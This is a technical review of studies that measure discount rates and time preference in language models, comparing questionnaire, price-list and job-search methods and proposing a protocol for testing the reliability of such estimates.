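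The conclusion about the future doesn't follow from the shape of the discount curve alone, because it also depends on how steep the curve is. A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.01 per day keeps 5% of a reward's value after five years, while an exponential agent with a rate of 5% a year keeps 78%. Mazeika and colleagues do not state the fitted rates in their text, and without them we can infer little from the shape about how much a model cares about the distant future.

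Preference reversals would be a more direct test. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes a classic question of this kind, a choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. The usual companion question offers the same sums today and tomorrow. A hyperbolic agent with any k waits for the $110 in the 30-day version, but it takes the $100 today only if k is above 0.1. With a lower k, it waits both times, as a patient exponential agent would.

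Testing patient models for preference reversals requires longer delays. A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.001 per day takes $100 today over $125 in a year, but prefers $125 in six years to $100 in five.

### Sixteen models from 2024 and 2025

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, measured much smaller rates. They told each model that it was choosing for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later, and asked it to explain its choice. The later sum rose in small steps, as shown below.

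| Delay | Later sum | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $100.10 to $105 | $0.10 |
| 6 months | $100.50 to $115 | $0.50 |
| 1 year | $101 to $120 | $1 |
| 5 years | $111 to $250 | $1 |

Fish and colleagues asked each of the 240 questions 20 times and swapped the order of the options in half of the repetitions. Most models ran at a temperature of 1.

They estimated the interest rate without using a likelihood. For each candidate rate, they worked out how an agent with exactly that rate would answer every question, and measured the average gap between those answers and the model's observed frequencies. Their estimate is the rate with the smallest gap. If a model waits more often as the sum rises, the best rate for a single delay is the one at which it switches from mostly taking the $100 to mostly waiting. The reliability score is one minus the smallest gap, so it is 1 for a model that switches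 cleanly and 0.5 for one that chooses either option with equal probability.

The table shows the yearly rates for seven of the sixteen models. The last column uses the one-year questions and treats the rates as continuously compounded.

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | Share left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 91% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 95% |
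| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 94% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 89% |

Across all sixteen models, the share of value left after a one-year delay ranged from 89% to 97%. With all four delays combined, the annual discount rate fell from 11.4% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus, and from 6.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 4.9% for GPT-5. For Google, it rose from 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3% for its newest model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

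Reliability showed a clearer trend, tending to rise with release date. It was 0.80 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.98 for GPT-5. Fish and colleagues also tested whether fifteen models could apply a discount rate specified by the user. The models chose correctly in 94% to 100% of cases, so an inability to do the arithmetic is unlikely to explain their default rates.

The hyperbolic claim also implies that a model's yearly rate should fall steadily as the delay grows, but twelve of the sixteen models showed the opposite, with a higher rate at five years than at one year. Some of these differences are small, and the five-year answers were less reliable for several models.

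Mazeika and colleagues used GPT-4o as their example of hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic agent with GPT-4o's one-month rate of 12.7% would have a rate of 12.0% at one year and 9.9% at five years, but GPT-4o's measured rates were 5.7% and 6.0%. A better description is a one-off discount of about 0.6% for any delay, followed by roughly 5% a year. This predicts 6.3% at six months, where the measured rate was 6.4%, and 5.2% at five years, a little below the measured 6.0%.

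The one-off discount is about 60 cents on $100. It could be present bias, with a β of 0.994, or a fixed charge for the inconvenience of waiting. The two can't be separated here because the immediate reward was always $100. Fish and colleagues mention such a charge as a possible reason one-month rates tend to be the highest. In one answer, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month. The stated reasons were that tracking a future payment would cost most users more than $5 and that the payer might default.

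### Discount factors above 1

Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, asked seven models for amounts instead of choices. The models, which included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1, stated how much money in one year, and how much in ten years, would be as attractive as $100 now. Each model answered 100 times at a temperature of 0.7. The questions came from a survey of people in 53 countries.

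Two answers are just enough to calculate the two parameters of quasi-hyperbolic discounting. With δ as a yearly discount factor, indifference means

100 = β × δ × X

100 = β × δ^10 × Y

Dividing one equation by the other removes β and gives δ = (X / Y)^(1/9). The first equation then gives β = 100 / (δX).

Erdem and Ashok report a δ above 1 for o3-mini, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and a model they call GPT 4.0. A δ above 1 means that a reward gains value with each year of delay, so an agent with no present bias would rather receive $100 next year than today. Erdem and Ashok take these values as a sign that the models' answers may lack coherent reasoning.

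However, the values do not match the answers in their own table. By the formula, δ can exceed 1 only if X is larger than Y, meaning that the model asks for less after ten years than after one. The models' median answers ranged from $100 to $110 for one year and from $150 to $310 for ten. The highest δ that any combination of these medians allows is

(110 / 150)^(1/9) = 0.97

and the lowest is 0.88. An error in the calculation seems more likely than models that value money more the later it comes.

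The paper also reports a β of 1.13 for Gemini, and this one does fit the formula. The formula gives this value if the answers were $100 for one year and about $300 for ten, so Gemini apparently asked for nothing extra to wait one year but three times the money to wait ten. A β above 1 here means the average yearly rate is higher over ten years than over one, which is the reverse of present bias.

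The typical answers show a milder version of the same pattern. The median across the seven models was $105 for one year, or 5% interest, and $259 for ten years, which to the nearest dollar is 10% interest compounded annually. Together they give δ = 0.90 and β = 1.05. A model could produce a β above 1 by applying a familiar interest rate to each question and choosing a higher one for the longer period, without having any special attitude to the present.

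The share of value left after a year can be calculated from the first answer alone, without β or δ. It ranges from 91% to 100% for the seven models and was typically no more than 50% for people in the survey. Erdem and Ashok found a median one-year answer of $200 when they pooled the 53 countries with the seven models. Leaving out the models could not lower that median, because their answers were all below it.

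### Models released in 2026

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave the Monetary Choice Questionnaire to seven models in September 2026. Three were Chinese (Kimi K3, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro) and four were American (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the Opus and Sonnet versions of Claude 5.5). Each model completed the questionnaire 30 times under neutral conditions, each time in a new conversation at the provider's default temperature. They shuffled the items and put the immediate reward first in half of the runs.

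The questionnaire has been public for decades, so models may have seen it in training. To guard against memorised answers, Ozer and Nti multiplied all the amounts by 1.3 in half of the runs. This does not change the k at which each item's two options are equally attractive.

The median k ranged from 0.0003 for the most patient model to 0.006 for the least patient. At those rates, a reward delayed by a year keeps 90% and 31% of its value, respectively. That spread is much wider than Fish and colleagues found among sixteen models, partly because the questionnaire covers a much wider range of discount rates. But the questionnaire's lowest score converts to 94%, so it can't distinguish between models whose rates leave 95% and 99%.

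The 31% figure is also an extrapolation, since no item has a delay longer than 186 days. An agent with a k of about 0.006 is indifferent between $40 today and $55 in 62 days. That indifference point implies that a reward delayed by a year keeps 31% of its value if the agent discounts hyperbolically, but only 15% if it discounts exponentially.

### Why studies disagree about whether models are patient

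The table brings the results together. The human figures are the ones that each study used for comparison.

| Study | Models | Share left after a year | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goli and Singh | GPT-4, choice only | 31% to 37% | 77% to 96% |
| Goli and Singh | GPT-4, reasoning first | 40% to 45% | 77% to 96% |
| Fish and colleagues | 16 models from 2024 and 2025 | 89% to 97% | No comparison |
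| Erdem and Ashok | 7 models | 91% to 100% | 50% or less |
| Ozer and Nti | 7 models from 2026 | 31% to 90% | No comparison |

Part of the disagreement comes from the human figures, which vary as much as those for the models. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call language models more patient than people because a reward delayed by a year keeps 52% to 63% of its value at their models' k of 0.0016 to 0.0025, but only 17% at the k of 0.013 measured for the human controls in the original questionnaire study. The GPT-4 of 2023 was also more patient than those controls. Its yearly rate of about 2 is equivalent over one year to a k of 0.0055, less than half theirs. A claim that a model is more patient than people therefore means little unless the model is compared with people who answered the same questions.

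Newer models are probably more patient than GPT-4 was in 2023. GPT-4 turned down most offers to double its money in a year, whereas GPT-4o usually accepted a 6% return. But no study has asked both models the same questions, and the prompts differed in several ways. Goli and Singh tested some of these differences on GPT-4. Letting it reason first raised the share of a reward's value left after a year's delay by roughly 10 percentage points, and the share was 46% when the prompt used dollars instead of tokens. Neither change brought the share close to the 94% measured for GPT-4o, so something else must explain most of the gap.

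The role the prompt gives the model could partly explain the difference. Goli and Singh asked the model to be a survey participant, while Fish and colleagues asked it to choose on a user's behalf. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model that had answered a price list was asked how it had chosen its answer. It replied that it had recognised a test of impatience, recalled that people discount hyperbolically and estimated a plausible point for a person to switch. This explanation may not describe what produced the answer, but a model that imitates a typical respondent would look impatient in a survey and could still give a user patient advice.

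The range of offers limits which rates a study can report. Fish and colleagues considered combined rates of up to 20% a year, at which money delayed by a year keeps 82% of its value. An agent with GPT-4's rate of 200% would have taken the $100 in every one of their questions, but its combined score could not have exceeded 20%. This limit cannot explain why GPT-4o looked so patient, because GPT-4o accepted small premiums for waiting.

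The questionnaire's range doesn't explain its higher rates either. Its least generous item pays 5.7% annual interest for waiting, and the items at the next level pay about 14%. If the models in Fish and colleagues' study answered the questionnaire as they answered that study's questions, they would all score 0.00016 or 0.00025. Ozer and Nti's medians of 0.0003 to 0.006 are all higher, as are the scores of the Claude and Gemini models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested. The models differ between studies, but that alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. The questionnaire's wording, smaller sums or shorter delays may lead models to answer more impatiently.

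Converting results from short delays to a yearly rate can also exaggerate impatience. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's choices over one-month delays implied a yearly rate of 24.8%. If that rate held all year, a reward delayed by a year would keep 78% of its value, but the model's answers to the one-year questions implied 89%. The one-month rate amounts to a premium of only $2.09 on $100, and a small fixed premium for a wait of any length would make up much of that.

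Differences in units also make the results hard to compare. A k of 0.0016 per day amounts to 58% simple interest a year, though the number looks tiny next to a yearly rate of 5%. Goli and Singh use δ for a yearly rate, so their δ of 2 means very steep discounting, while in Erdem and Ashok's notation any δ above 1 means that the agent values later rewards more. Discount factors from multi-round games or simulated job searches are even harder to compare, because they can be converted to a yearly figure only if the rounds have a stated length.

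## Do the estimates survive a change of prompt or sampling settings?

The studies behind these discount rates differ in wording, amounts and settings as well as in the models they tested. How much of the spread in k these differences in method can explain depends on whether k stays the same when the same prompt is repeated, when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning, and when a different set of questions is used. An estimate can pass one of these tests and fail the other two, so each needs its own statistic.

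| What changes | Statistic | Value if the estimate is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Standard deviation of ln k across repeated runs of all the questions | The standard error that the fit predicts |
| Wording, labels or order | Share of questions with the same answer before and after the change | The share for two runs of the unchanged prompt |
| The amounts and delays | Ratio of the two estimates of k | 1, give or take sampling error |

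The logarithm turns ratios into differences, which suits a parameter that varies over several orders of magnitude. A standard deviation of 0.15 in ln k means that about two-thirds of the repeats fall within about 15% of the typical value. The second statistic needs a baseline because an agent whose choices are partly random gives different answers even to the same prompt. An agent that chooses the later reward 75% of the time gives matching answers in only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of pairs, so 60% agreement after a rewording would not indicate that the rewording changed its choices.

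### How consistent are people?

Even for people, estimates of time preference are less stable than one might expect. In *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis (2023) reanalysed an experiment in which 37 people each answered three sets of 100 questions. In one set, the later reward always took twice as long to arrive as the sooner one. In another, the two rewards were always 30 days apart, and in the third, the later reward was always twice as large. If k is a stable trait, people with a high k in one set should have a high k in the others.

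The correlation between the first two sets had a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.78. For the other two pairs, the intervals ran from about −0.05 to 0.45, so there may have been no relationship. Ballard and colleagues also fitted 11 other models, and their estimates were no more consistent. Of the 37 parameters in those models, only two had clearly positive correlations for all three pairs of sets. Both measured a general leaning towards one option, not a response to amounts or delays.

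Noisy measurement would produce these low correlations even if people had stable discount rates. When Ballard and colleagues simulated people with known parameters answering the 27 items of the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, the true and estimated values for the exponential and hyperbolic models correlated at only 0.33 to 0.51. With a set of 380 questions, the correlations were 0.85 to 0.98. If two question sets each recover k with a correlation of 0.42 and their errors are unrelated, the two estimates will correlate at only 0.42 × 0.42 ≈ 0.18, even if everyone's k is stable. The three sets of 100 questions also recovered k poorly, partly because the experimenters had tailored them to each person. In two of the sets, most people chose the same option at least 85% of the time, and such one-sided answers contain little information.

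Researchers can avoid part of this problem with language-model agents by asking them hundreds of questions repeatedly. But a correlation is a poor statistic for these agents. It depends on how much they differ, so a group of models with similar discount rates would show a low correlation even if the researcher measured each one precisely. It also requires many agents, since with 12 models a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about −0.10 to 0.83. The ratio of two estimates is informative even for a single model.

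### Asking again, at the same temperature or another

Greedy decoding gives the same answer each time a prompt is repeated, so the standard deviation of ln k across repeats is zero whether or not the model has a stable preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used greedy decoding in all their discounting experiments, and they caution that the models may behave differently under sampling.

At temperatures above zero, the answers vary and so does the estimate. If an agent answers in one token and follows the logistic rule, a higher temperature doesn't change k but makes the estimate noisier. In the earlier worked example, with k = 0.0071 and 40 answers, the standard error of k would be about 0.0002 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.0004 at 1 and 0.0008 at 2. Collecting more answers would offset the added noise.

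*Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters* (Yee and Koh, 2026) measures how temperature affects estimates of eight parameters: loss aversion, overconfidence, herding, anchoring, extrapolation of trends, probability weighting, a tendency to sell winning investments too early, and a tendency to judge companies by their stories. Discounting is not among them. Yee and Koh estimated the parameters in GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and repeated the analysis at four temperatures. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) stayed below 0.15 up to a temperature of 0.7, but exceeded 0.30 at 1.0.

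If discounting behaved the same way, a k of 0.0020 would typically land between 0.0017 and 0.0023 at the lower temperatures, but between about 0.0015 and 0.0027 at 1.0. It might not, because the standard error for single-token choices rises at most in proportion to temperature, or by at most 43% between 0.7 and 1.0, while Yee and Koh's figures at least doubled. Some of their tasks asked for forecasts or valuations instead of a choice between two options, which leaves more room for temperature to change the answer. Yee and Koh recommend a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for measurement. That should reduce noise, but we can't tell from a coefficient of variation whether the average estimate changed. For a model that reasons before answering, the average k may well depend on temperature.

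They also compared GPT-4o with the older GPT-4 and found correlations above 0.85 between the parameter estimates. If they calculated these correlations across the eight parameters, they are weak evidence of stability. Some of the parameters are around 0.1 and others are above 1, so two models' estimates could differ substantially on every parameter and still correlate highly.

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, a study of 12 models, asked the same discounting questions repeatedly. Grok-3 and Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer on every trial, while Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o varied their answers to the same prompt. GPT-4o's choices had looked fairly orderly in Fish and colleagues' study, where it explained each one.

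The answer format could explain the difference. The prompt listed eight choices at once, each between a sum in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The sooner sum fell from 20 cents to 13, and the model had to reply with only the number of the first question at which it would wait. A model without hidden reasoning therefore had to work through eight comparisons before producing a single digit. The digit also has large consequences for k. With both rewards delayed, a hyperbolic agent is indifferent between S cents in 7 days and 20 cents in 28 days when

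k = (20 − S) / (28S − 140)

An agent that first chooses to wait at question 2, where the sooner sum is 19 cents, has a k below 0.0026. If it first waits at question 3, k is between 0.0026 and 0.0055, and at question 7 it is between 0.018 and 0.024. Moving the first wait by a few questions can therefore change k tenfold.

### Swapping the order of the options

Changing the order of two options should not affect an agent's choice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested this on 30 models. Each model answered 960 prompts that offered $20,000 in 6 months or a much larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in 10 years. Most prompts also gave a time horizon, from one month to 50 years, and told the model to choose the option with the greatest benefit within that time. The prompts varied the order of the options, their labels and the framing, for example by casting the decision-maker as the head of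 a household or a committee.

With a horizon of one, two or five years, the right answer does not depend on patience, because only the $20,000 arrives in time. The table shows how four of the models did at these three horizons.

| Model | Chose the sum that arrives too late (1, 2, 5 years) | Same choice after swapping the order (1, 2, 5 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 47%, 50%, 53% | 6%, 0%, 6% |
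| Qwen3-4B | 55%, 82%, 92% | 23%, 65%, 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0%, 1%, 3% | 100%, 98%, 94% |

In about half of its choices, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the paper's main model, picked a sum it could not receive in time. It mostly picked whichever option came first, and the size of the reward and the labels hardly mattered. The last column shows that it almost never made the same choice when the order of the options was swapped, whereas a model choosing at random would do so in half of the pairs.

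Several frontier models, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose the deliverable option in 95% to 100% of these prompts. The Claude models switched abruptly from the short option to the long one at a horizon of 10 years, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that this shows they used a crude rule. But a model that reasoned correctly would switch at the same point, because the long option always took exactly 10 years to arrive. Varying the arrival date would show which explanation is right.

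A model can pass an order test on one kind of question and fail it on another. When the prompt gave no horizon, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 made the same choice in 92% of swapped pairs and nearly always preferred the 10-year sum. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the reverse pattern. It handled the one- to five-year horizons well, but without a horizon it chose the 10-year sum 94% of the time when that option came second and 17% of the time when it came first. A researcher who fitted only the pooled answers would see an average of 55% and conclude that the model was nearly indifferent between the two offers.

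A change of framing is harder to classify as irrelevant. Some models shifted by more than 20 percentage points across the eight framings, but one framing emphasised long-term thinking, and a cooperative model should presumably take that emphasis into account.

### Prompts that should change the answer

An estimate of k should change when the prompt tells the model to value the future, because that prompt is not equivalent to the original. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* measures this change as the model's "manipulability". The researchers told each model to be future-oriented in one condition and present-oriented in another, converted its answers to the 20-cent questions into discount factors, and subtracted the present-oriented average from the future-oriented one. The factors cover the extra three weeks of waiting and range from 0.62 to 0.95, so the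 largest possible difference is 0.33.

DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to that maximum. The other ten models did not, and some, including GPT-4o, discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented. The study classes only the first two as reasoning models, so the score may partly measure whether a model can handle the format. A patient answer to this prompt is a low number, but a model that loosely associates "future" with "later" might give a high one. Asking the eight questions separately, with "now" and "later" as the answers, would test that.

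The scale also has a ceiling. A model that keeps 89% or more of a reward's value over a year, as all sixteen models in Fish and colleagues' study did, keeps over 99% over three weeks. It would give the most patient possible answer by default, so the future-oriented instruction could not raise its score, and any change would have to come from the present-oriented instruction.

DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini also became more patient when told they were a finance minister and less patient when told they were living through a national disaster. No model responded when told it was a person living in Iran, the USA or Europe. The study counts this as a failure to personalise, but it's unclear what the correct response would be, since knowing where someone lives tells you little about how patient they are.

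Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested a more specific role. They gave Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B the Monetary Choice Questionnaire under two personas. The heroin persona matched the average patient in Kirby and colleagues' study, a 36-year-old who had used heroin for about eight years and was now in outpatient treatment. The "default" was also a persona, a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances, so the default scores of 0.0025 and 0.0016 describe the models playing an ordinary adult. The human controls scored 0.013.

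The heroin persona raised k by a factor of about 1.6 in both models, to 0.0041 in the smaller and 0.0025 in the larger. The real patients' k was 1.9 times that of the controls, so Rios-Sialer and colleagues consider the relative effect roughly realistic. But a single answer on this questionnaire can have a larger effect. For example, an agent might answer as if its k were 0.0016, except that it takes the immediate money on one of the three items with a toss-up point of 0.0025. If it also takes the immediate money on a second of those items, its score rises to 0.0039, or 2.4 times as high. Both models shifted in the expected direction, but with one greedy run of 27 items per persona, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Yee and Koh, who used 100 runs per profile for each model, found that a loss-averse profile raised estimated loss aversion from 1.12 to 3.00.

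### The same items with different amounts

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also ran the binary search described earlier on all 27 items to find the later amount at which each answer switched. If a model discounts hyperbolically, every item should give roughly the same k, and that k should match the questionnaire score. The table shows how far the results were from this prediction. The medians include only items for which the search found a switching point.

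| Model and persona | Questionnaire k | Answer only: items with a switching point | Answer only: median k | Reasoning first: items with a switching point | Reasoning first: median k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, default | 0.0025 | 26 of 27 | 0.018 | 10 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin | 0.0041 | 24 of 27 | 0.033 | 3 of 27 | 0.117 |
| Qwen3-8B, default | 0.0016 | 8 of 27 | 0.057 | 12 of 27 | 0.046 |
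| Qwen3-8B, heroin | 0.0025 | 9 of 27 | 0.002 | 13 of 27 | 0.012 |

For the default persona without reasoning, the two methods' estimates of the discount rate differ by a factor of 7 in the smaller model and 36 in the larger one. At Qwen3-8B's questionnaire score, a reward delayed by a year keeps 63% of its value, but at the median from the search it keeps 5%. The heroin persona made Qwen3-8B less patient according to the questionnaire but more patient according to the search, where the median fell from 0.057 to 0.002.

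Part of the disagreement comes from the items that the medians leave out. Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret a missing switching point as extreme impatience, since it can mean that the model refused to wait even for 20 times the money. That can't be true of all 19 missing items for Qwen3-8B with the default persona. Its questionnaire score of 0.0016, with two inconsistent answers, means that it took the immediate money on at most 11 items, so on at least eight of the missing items it agreed to wait for the original, much smaller sum. On those items, it either waits whatever the amount or waits for a small premium and refuses a large one. The paper includes an example of the first behaviour. With the heroin persona and written reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose to wait 117 days for $54 when it could have had $54 immediately.

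Leaving out the missing items can also reverse a comparison. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, its formulaic arguments for having cash now led it to refuse a delayed payment 20 times larger on many more items. For example, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. Yet its mean k fell from 0.076 to 0.043, because the items on which it was most impatient were left out of the mean.

Another part of the disagreement comes from the questionnaire, which can hide irregular discounting because it pairs short delays with large premiums and long delays with small ones. A model that waits whenever it gets at least 25% more money, however long the delay, would take the immediate money on every item at the four lowest levels of k and wait on all the rest. It would score 0.0039 with perfect consistency, but its switching points would imply a k of 0.25 divided by the delay, which is 0.036 for 7 days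 and 0.0013 for 186 days. The scores that Ozer and Nti measured in 2026 models could conceal a similar pattern. The Qwen models were more erratic than this hypothetical one, with a k as high as 0.657 on one item for Qwen3-4B.

Written reasoning reduced the number of switching points in Qwen3-4B, from 26 to 10 with the default persona and from 24 to 3 with the heroin persona, but increased it in Qwen3-8B, from 8 to 12 and from 9 to 13. With the heroin persona, Qwen3-8B's reasoning often mentioned recovery and self-control, and the model chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original items. It seems to have drawn on advice given to people in treatment rather than on how those people choose. Two models from one family are too few to show whether size caused the difference, but the results show that a researcher can't predict the effect of reasoning on one model from its effect on another.

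The reasoning also did not always support the answer. With the heroin persona, Qwen3-4B preferred $47 today to $924 in 160 days but chose to wait for $925, and it gave nearly the same argument for taking the immediate money both times. Switching there gives k = (925/47 − 1)/160 = 0.117, the median for the whole condition. Under greedy decoding, such a switching point looks exact to the dollar even if the model is almost equally likely to choose either option over a wide range of amounts.

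### A protocol for testing reliability

These results suggest the following procedure for anyone who wants to publish a discount rate for a language-model agent.

1. Record the model version, system prompt, temperature and reasoning setting, and treat a change in any of them as a new condition. If the prompt includes a persona, report the rate as that of the model in that role.

2. Begin with questions that have a right answer. The model should take the sooner of two equal sums and should wait more often as the later sum grows. If it fails, do not report a k.

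3. Simulate agents with plausible values of k and m on the exact questions planned, and check that the fit recovers them. This is Ballard and colleagues' main recommendation, and it matters even more for models than for people. Their best-performing set offered $100 now or $120 to $500 in 2 to 38 months. Even the least generous of those offers pays almost 6% a year, so a model with a rate of 5% would wait every time and reveal almost nothing about its k.

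4. Ask every question in both orders and report k for each order separately, as well as the combined estimate.

5. Repeat the whole set on different days. For a model that answers in one token, also use two temperatures and check that k stays the same. For a model that reasons first, report k at the temperature that users will encounter.

6. Write at least five versions of the prompt that mean the same thing, and calculate the uncertainty from the differences between versions.

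7. Use a second question set in which large and small premiums each appear with both short and long delays. Report the ratio of the two estimates of k.

8. Include one instruction to be patient and one to be impatient. A measure that does not respond to either is probably not measuring time preference.

9. Keep refusals and questions without a switching point in the results. A refusal of 20 times the money still sets a lower bound on k, and a likelihood fit can use that answer like any other.

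Steps 4, 6 and 7 require 12,000 answers per model, given two sets of 30 questions, two orders, five wordings and 20 repeats. An open-weight model that answers in one token needs only 600 prompts, because its logits give the answer probabilities without repeated sampling.

Step 6 will usually have the largest effect on the published uncertainty. Suppose five wordings give k = 0.0010, 0.0014, 0.0020, 0.0028 and 0.0040, and each estimate of ln k has a standard error of 0.2. Pooling them as if wording made no difference gives a k of 0.0020, with a 95% interval from 0.0017 to 0.0024. If we instead treat the five wordings as a sample of all the ways to ask the question, the interval runs from 0.0010 to 0.0039. Adding new wordings would narrow this second interval much more than repeating the same five.

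The spread between wordings also limits comparisons between models. If wordings vary this much and two studies each test one model with one wording, their estimates will differ by a factor of 1.5 or more about 60% of the time, even if the models have the same average k. Using the same wordings for both models helps to the extent that each wording shifts both estimates in the same direction. That is worth checking, since reasoning had opposite effects in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

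## Can a discount rate be recovered from a sequence of decisions?

Many language-model agents make decisions whose value depends on what they do next. Suppose an unemployed agent receives $150 a day in benefits and turns down a permanent job at $170 a day. The refusal makes sense only if the agent expects a better offer soon. Treated as an answer to a single question, it looks irrational, because the agent chose less money both now and later. To learn anything about the agent's patience, we have to work out what offers it expects and which of them it would accept.

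The likelihood therefore has to include a plan. If s is the agent's situation and a an action, the usual choice rule gives

P(a | s) = exp(m × Q(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(m × Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) = u(s, a) + δ × E[V(s′)], where V(s′) = max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

Here u is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and V is the value of that situation if the agent chooses well from then on. The values in one situation depend on the values in the next, as described by a Bellman equation. Economists call the study of such models dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), both fields arrive at the same softmax choice probabilities.

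Fitting a discount rate to a sequence of decisions takes a lot of computation because it requires modeling the agent's planning. Oğuz and Bray (2026) explain in *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the standard method, which John Rust published in 1987, solves the Bellman equation again every time it evaluates the likelihood. They also note that researchers usually assume a discount factor instead of estimating one. Simulation-based inference avoids the likelihood formula, but the simulated agents still have to plan.

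### The reservation wage

John McCall's 1970 job-search model is simple enough to solve by hand. Each day, the agent receives a wage offer w from a known distribution. If it accepts, it earns w every day from then on, which is worth w / (1 − δ). If it refuses, it collects a benefit b today and sees a new offer tomorrow.

A higher offer makes accepting more attractive but does not change the value of refusing. The agent therefore has a threshold, the reservation wage R, at which the two are equal:

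R / (1 − δ) = b + δ × E[max(w, R)] / (1 − δ)

The last term is the value of tomorrow's offer, since the agent will take any wage above R and is otherwise in a position worth as much as a job at R. Let G(R) be the average amount by which an offer exceeds R, counting lower offers as zero. Then E[max(w, R)] = R + G(R), and the equation simplifies to

(1 − δ)(R − b) = δ × G(R)

Solving for δ gives the discount factor that a given threshold implies:

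δ = (R − b) / (R − b + G(R))

If offers are uniform between 0 and 1 and there is no benefit, G(R) = (1 − R)² / 2 and the formula becomes δ = 2R / (1 + R²).

| Lowest offer the agent accepts | Implied δ per period |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 0.27 | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.8 |
| 0.63 | 0.9 |
| 0.87 | 0.99 |

If the search can also end on any day with probability p, the agent weights tomorrow's payoffs by δ(1 − p), so the researcher divides the estimated weight by 1 − p to get δ.

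### Language models looking for work

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) applied this to eight open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. In each experiment, the researchers fixed the benefit, the mean and spread of normally distributed offers, and a daily chance of dying, then asked the model to accept or reject each of a range of wages. The sequence was only described to the model, which did not go through a search step by step.

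To find a threshold, they fitted one acceptance probability below a switching point and another above it. They kept the threshold only if the two probabilities fit the answers better than a single one by BIC, the language model accepted more often above the switching point, and it made the wrong choice less than half the time on each side. They then looked for a discount factor that produced that threshold. The sample sizes in their regressions suggest how often they found one.

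| Model | Experiments with a threshold | Of these, with a discount factor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1,080 | 874 | 81% |
| Phi 4 | 1,029 | 700 | 68% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1,030 | 736 | 71% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1,044 | 626 | 60% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 758 | 324 | 43% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 618 | 273 | 44% |
| OLMo 2 | 226 | 186 | 82% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 134 | Practically none | About 0% |

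OLMo 2's 82% is misleading because the model rarely had a threshold. If it faced at least as many experiments as Gemma 3, a discount factor explained its choices in no more than 17% of them. The two versions of Phi 4 trained to reason did worse than the ordinary one. In many of the failures, the model's threshold was below the benefit, so it accepted jobs that paid less than unemployment, which no positive discount factor can explain.

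Where a discount factor existed, it averaged between 0.2 and 0.8 for most models, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 within the same model and prompt. These factors are per day because the job-search prompt describes daily wages. At 0.8 per day, a reward keeps about 0.1% of its value after a month. In single-question studies, the models' choices typically implied that a reward keeps most of its value over that time.

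These numbers probably do not measure impatience. Cook and colleagues told the models to maximise their lifetime income, so the only reason to discount future income was the chance of dying. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have a δ of 1. A lower δ means that the model accepted too early, which could result from poor planning.

The variation in the estimates also suggests that the models were not using a fixed δ. The estimate rose with the average offer in six of the seven models that had one, and fell as the benefit rose in four. A rule of thumb such as "accept anything above the average offer" would produce the same pattern. With offers averaging $200 and a standard deviation of $30, this rule implies a δ of 0.81 if the benefit is $150 and 0.89 if it is $100. However, the rule also implies a lower δ when offers are more spread out, and the estimates do not show this.

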